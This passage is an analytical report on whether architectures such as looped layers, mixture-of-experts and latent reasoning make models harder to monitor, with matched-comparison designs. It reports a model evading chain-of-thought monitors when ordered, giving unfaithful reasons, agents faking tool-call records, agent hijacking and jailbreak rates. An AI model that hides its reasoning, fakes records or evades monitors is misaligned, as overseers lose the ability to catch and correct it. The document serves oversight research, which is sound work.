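Larger models have mostly used few loops. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, an MoE model with 20 billion parameters, uses two. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two loops brought only small gains and made training less stable. If this holds at Astra's scale, companies won't have much reason to add more loops, but they do have a reason to use at least two. Raschka cites a study of looped MoE models called SMELT, which estimated that looping part of the model twice saves 7 to 18% of the training compute when computation per token, total parameters and cache are held equal.

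Nobody has established how much depth is too much. The same post quotes a threshold from Fabien Roger of Anthropic, who would say that a model no longer relies mainly on text once it can do more than 100,000 serial operations without writing any text. By his count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times before reaching the threshold. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks a limit like this is far too loose. Experts in circuit complexity have told him that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low. His objection seems strong, because a model may need only a little hidden planning to get around a monitor. In an incident involving Hugging Face, AI agents faked records of their own tool calls, and a model that can do this might gain room for more hidden reasoning.

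### Has Astra become harder to monitor?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's chain of thought reveals substantially less than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows three of the tests. The UK AI Security Institute ran the second.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its chain of thought (750–1,250 tokens long) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
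| Length of competition maths problems it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor of the chain of thought catches, when the model has orders to evade it | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The first test gives the model instructions such as to alternate between upper and lower case, or to think about something else. A model that can do this on request could also keep incriminating thoughts out of its text. In one example, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered a history question correctly.

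The second result is the most directly relevant to depth because it measures what the model can do in a single pass. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

In tests where nobody told Astra to hide anything, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap closed as the chains got longer. The gap remained on tests of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. On the health questions, the opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a seemingly independent reason.

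Astra still can't hide long reasoning. OpenAI gave it a programming task and a secret mathematics problem that normally takes it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of these problems while doing the programming task, but a monitor that saw both its text and its actions caught it every time. Astra can now do much more reasoning without writing it down, but, as we would expect from the argument from depth, it still can't solve problems that need thousands of tokens this way.

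OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the increase in control over the chain of thought. The increase occurred during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training caused it. But OpenAI also found that this control was correlated with the ability to solve problems without writing, and it doesn't say in the system card what caused that ability to grow. Redwood thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

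A rough calculation shows that greater depth could be enough to explain Astra's advantage over Sol in unwritten reasoning. The post about Astra cites experiments on open models in which the time horizon for such reasoning doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. Astra's horizon is 8.6 times Sol's, or about 3.1 doublings, which would correspond to 2.3 times as many layers. This fits Redwood's guess of a two- or threefold increase. However, the post gives the 1.3 figure with little confidence, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers because they reuse the same weights. Better training could also explain the jump without any change in depth.

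Raschka prefers a simpler explanation for the shorter text, that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, needs about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and few people would conclude that Sol is much harder to understand. Fewer mistakes and less backtracking could explain a shorter chain of thought on an ordinary problem, but not why Astra wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought but didn't ask it to evade the monitor.

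### Does reasoning have to be in text?

All these concerns assume that overseers lose a lot when reasoning moves out of text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested this by giving models mathematics problems and other questions along with a hint, such as a leaked answer or the user's opinion, and checking whether a monitor could tell that the model had relied on it. Some models reasoned in text and others in a few unwritten vectors. For the second kind, a monitor can use probes on the activations or a method that translates the vectors back into words.

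Whether the reasoning was written down mattered less than the type of task and how much access the monitor had to the model's internals. One task property that mattered was whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that supports it. A model that copies the answer to a hard mathematics problem still has to invent a derivation, while on a question of opinion it can easily find a plausible reason. A written chain of thought may therefore reveal little when the model doesn't need it.

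The experiment doesn't test the strongest argument for written reasoning, though. Relying on a hint takes so little serial computation that even an ordinary transformer can do it without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues are mainly concerned with long plans, which an ordinary transformer has to write out but a latent-reasoning model doesn't. Also, only the developer of a closed model has access to its internals.

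A more realistic case is DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens in parallel and refines them over several steps. It passes unreadable vectors from step to step along with the draft, so its depth is high by Redwood's measure. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, partly because researchers can often work out what the vectors encode. The paper warns that this may not hold for other designs, or after a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes. Redwood doubts that reading a model's internals can fully replace reading text, and expects this to work less well as models grow.

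### Testing for hidden reasoning and reporting it

Depth shows what a model could do in principle, so direct tests of unwritten reasoning are more informative where they exist. Raschka reports two that compare designs. In the first, researchers looped models through the same layers more than once, without adding parameters. The models did better on multi-step mathematics but could memorise no more facts than before, which suggests that looping specifically improves reasoning. The second tested the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes the final vector of one token into the input for the next, allowing a very long opaque path. A billion-parameter version wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy. The effect disappeared after instruction tuning, so a design that allows hidden reasoning doesn't always produce it.

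For commercial models, the public has to rely on what companies choose to disclose. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that current methods of oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. It recommends that developers track and report changes.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) sets out how they could do this. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the architecture, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. To protect trade secrets, a company could state the depth as a multiple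 of an open model's. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 has this form, but GPT-4's depth is secret.

Companies would also publish their evidence on monitorability, let outsiders check it and run their own tests, and explain in advance how they would weigh performance against monitorability when choosing an architecture. Redwood's suggested tests give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measure how often it completes the side task without a monitor noticing. Testers would first ask the model to avoid detection, then optimise the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning matters because a model might otherwise hide how well it can evade the monitor.

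A depth report wouldn't cover everything that agents might send each other in unreadable form, because sharing parts of a cache can add a lot of hidden communication but very little depth. Reporting only the depth in current use would also miss how far it could be increased, so Redwood suggests that companies consider the greatest depth at which a model could readily run and still perform well.

The missing experiment for hybrids would be fairly easy to run, because Moonshot has already trained a Kimi Linear hybrid and a full-attention model by the same recipe. Researchers could give both models a long series of swaps between a few labelled boxes, forbid written reasoning, and ask where one object ends up. Swaps are a better test than arithmetic, where multiplying by zero or rounding a division can make the earlier steps irrelevant and let the model guess. If the hybrid could follow much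 longer series than the full-attention model, its extra depth would be a practical problem for monitors.

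## Separating the effect of architecture from the effect of training

Most models that people compare come from different companies, which trained them on different text and gave them different safety training. If an MoE model turns out less safe than a dense one, the cause may be its training rather than its experts. The two models that Moonshot trained for *Kimi Linear*, by contrast, differ in little besides their attention layers.

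Suppose company A's dense model answers 10% of jailbreaks and company B's MoE model answers 60%. To find out why, we would need two more models, an MoE model with A's training and a dense model with B's. If these answered 15% and 55% respectively, training would explain nearly all of the gap; if the figures were reversed, architecture would. If both answered 10%, the harm would come only from combining B's training with the MoE design. This is quite possible, since safety training that makes a dense model safe may only teach an MoE model to avoid its unsafe experts.

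### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a comparison of this kind in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, websites or files that an agent works on. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login credentials. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

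These gaps are too large to be noise, but they are almost no evidence about the effect of architecture. Both R1-0528 and gpt-oss are MoE models. If the 8% is a simple average over the four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, and that only if the other three refused all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the architectures of those three. R1 and R1-0528 have the same architecture, so any difference in security between them must come from training.

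The later reports on DeepSeek and Kimi models contain no figures for jailbreaks or hijacking. CAISI (2026) measured only ability and cost in DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI measured ability and censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The weights are the same in both languages, so this difference must have come from the training text or later training.

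*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be so far behind the American models because of distillation, or training on another model's outputs, which would make the gap an effect of training.

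CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2 make it hard to attribute DeepSeek's weakness to hijacking to its architecture. GLM-5.2 is a large MoE model and probably uses sparse attention, since GLM-5 and GLM-5.3 do. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It also withstood automated attacks tailored to each model for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American models. It refused most malicious hacking requests, with or without a public jailbreak, but never refused when it had to develop an exploit as an agent.

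The comparison with closed models is also unsuitable for studying architectures, because CAISI compared whole products with models alone. It used the American models through their companies' services, with safeguards such as content filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers from downloaded weights. The comparison is still reasonable for someone choosing between them.

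### Changing only the training data

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much clearer case because Moonshot trained two versions of it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of the version it released, to make the open model less useful to attackers. The table gives the share of tasks solved on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

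| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyberattack material included | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that Moonshot's model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. DeepSeek's model scores between the two versions, so someone using this test to compare the two companies' architectures would reach opposite conclusions depending on which version of Moonshot's model they had.

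The effect is still small compared with the rise from K3's 33.3%. That rise probably comes mainly from the extra post-training, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* confirms. But K3.1 Pro also has sparse attention where K3 had full attention, so this second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. It still suggests that a model can get much better at hacking even when its developer leaves out the most obviously relevant data, perhaps because general programming skill carries over.

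### What to hold fixed

A matched comparison should train both models on the same text, split into the same tokens, and on the same safety data. It should also test them on the same software, at the same numerical precision, and with the same filters or none.

Using an identical training recipe for both models can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits a dense model may be too high for an MoE model. The collapse of some MoE models during unlearning may have been partly a tuning problem. Tuning each design separately with the same number of trial runs is better. Even then, equal amounts of safety training may leave one model refusing more than the other. A test of how fragile refusals are should therefore start from versions that refuse the same share of plainly harmful requests and the same share of harmless ones.

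Size is the hardest thing to match, because an MoE model has two sizes. The computation needed for training is roughly

$$C \approx 6\,A\,D,$$

where $A$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. An MoE model with 3 billion active parameters out of 30 billion needs about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations for a trillion tokens, the same as a dense model with 3 billion parameters. A dense model with 30 billion would need ten times as much. To keep the computation equal, researchers would have to train it on only 100 billion tokens, and then the two models would no longer share the same data.

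Matching an MoE model to a dense one by active parameters rather than total parameters can reverse which looks safer. Suppose that, with the same safety training, jailbreaks get usable instructions 20% of the time from a small dense model, 40% from a large one and 30% from the MoE model. The MoE model looks less safe than the small model, which matches its active parameters, but safer than the large one, which matches its total. This may be because the MoE model is between the other two in ability, and a more able model can do more with a disguised request. Researchers could check this by adding a dense model that matches the MoE model's scores on ordinary tests.

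The right way to match a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with a dense one depends on the question. A developer with a fixed computing budget should compare models with equal active parameters. For unlearning, total parameters matter more, because they limit how much knowledge the model can store. For reasoning that a model doesn't write out, neither count is a good guide, because opaque serial depth depends mainly on the number of layers. Qwen3-4B has about as many active parameters as the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it has 36 layers instead of 48.

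### Pairs from one developer

Comparing two models from the same developer is better than comparing models from different developers, but the two may still have been trained differently. In *SAFEX*, for example, jailbreaks weakened refusals more in Qwen3-30B-A3B than in the dense Qwen3-32B, which has nearly the same total size. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the dense model went through several stages of post-training that included reinforcement learning, while the MoE model learned mainly by imitating larger Qwen3 models. This difference in post-training could by itself explain why the jailbreaks weakened the MoE model's refusals more.

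Like the MoE model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B learned by imitation, so they would be better comparisons for it. The 4B model is about the size of the MoE model's active parameter count, and the 14B model is between its active and total sizes. If the MoE model lost more refusals than both, architecture would be a more likely cause. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on different text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either. Lai and colleagues' three models and Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* pair are far better matched, but both studies measured only ability.

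In a full experiment, researchers would train four models on the same text: an MoE model, a dense model with the same active parameters, a dense model with the same total parameters, and a hybrid version of the MoE model. They would give all four the same safety training, then test them with jailbreaks, agent hijacking and harmful fine-tuning. With 500 prompts per model, the margin of error on the difference between attack success rates of 30% and 35% is almost 6 points, so the researchers couldn't be sure the models differed. With 2,000 prompts, it is about 3 points. They should also repeat the safety training several times with different random seeds, because otherwise they might mistake chance variation between runs for an effect of the architecture.

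### Do different architectures make the same mistakes?

Two designs that are equally safe on average could still fail on different inputs, in which case each could catch some of the other's failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of language models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and one from Stanford's HELM project with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

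On HELM, where each question has three wrong answers, models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Random guessing understates how often unrelated models would agree, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If one wrong answer drew 75% of all errors and the other two split the rest equally, two unrelated models would agree 59% of the time. But for someone who wants one model to check another, it hardly matters whether the agreement comes from a shared bias or from an especially plausible wrong answer.

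Kim and colleagues then estimated which properties of a pair go with more agreement. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture label | +7.6 | – |
| One of the two is an MoE model | +0.1 to +0.5 | – |
| Both more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.6 |

The labels in the third row mostly record a model's family, so the row is weaker evidence that architecture matters than it looks. Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 have separate labels, though all three are dense transformers of much the same design. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE has the same label as dense models from its family. Many models with the same label are also fine-tuned from the same original weights, so naturally they make the same mistakes.

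The row for MoE models is more informative. Most of the 349 models are dense, so a pair that includes an MoE model usually also includes a dense one. If MoE models made different mistakes from dense models, these pairs would agree less often than two dense models. They agreed about as often, and the data rule out a drop of much more than half a point. This result may not hold for current models, because the MoE models in the sample are mostly from 2024 or earlier, when routing was less sparse, and some seem from their names to combine copies of dense models. The questions were also too short to reveal mistakes caused by a skipped passage or an overwritten memory.

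The estimates include no separate term for hybrids or state-space models. But Kim and colleagues have published their data, and the Hugging Face collection contains a state-space model and a transformer of similar size from one developer, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and Falcon3-7B. Anyone could check whether those two share fewer mistakes than two comparable transformers do.

On HELM, how often two models give the same wrong answer depends more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer. More accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, even when different companies built them. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. If the rest is real, models are becoming less useful as checks on each other as they improve.

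There is much less evidence on whether attacks transfer between architectures. *Security Stress Test*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek had redesigned the attention layers and the residual stream between the two releases, so the weakness survived large changes in architecture. But both are MoE models with sparse attention, and DeepSeek did the safety training for both. GLM-5.2 resisted the public hijacking attacks despite having a design broadly similar to V3.2's. These cases suggest that an attack's success depends more on training than on architecture, but two cases with different kinds of attack can't establish this.

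### Using one model to check another

When a model and its checker both get a HELM question wrong, the checker can detect a problem only if their wrong answers differ. At 60% agreement, they differ in 40% of such cases, compared with 67% if both picked wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared wrong answers as correct.

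Adding checkers helps less than one might hope. In a simulation of hiring, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a bad fit, so not every shared rejection was a mistake. But a company that screens requests with several monitors should expect the same pattern, with more harmful requests getting past all of them than if the monitors made errors independently.

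A checker with a different architecture should help most against failures caused by the architecture. If a hybrid agent has lost an early instruction from its memory, a full-attention model that rereads the conversation may still find it. A second copy of the same hybrid might do just as well if it sees only the instructions and the proposed action, since it then has little to keep in memory. For jailbreaks and false beliefs picked up from training text, a model with different training is probably a better choice than one with a different architecture. Similarity is sometimes an advantage. Because Mamba reacts to text that disrupts a model's memory, CLASP uses it to detect such text.

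A checker needs to be accurate as well as different from the model it checks. In the hiring simulation, firms got the best applicants when they used the newest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did. Kim and colleagues advise testing each combination of model and judge against known answers. For a safety monitor, that means planting opportunities for violations in the agent's work and counting how many of the violations it commits get past the monitor.
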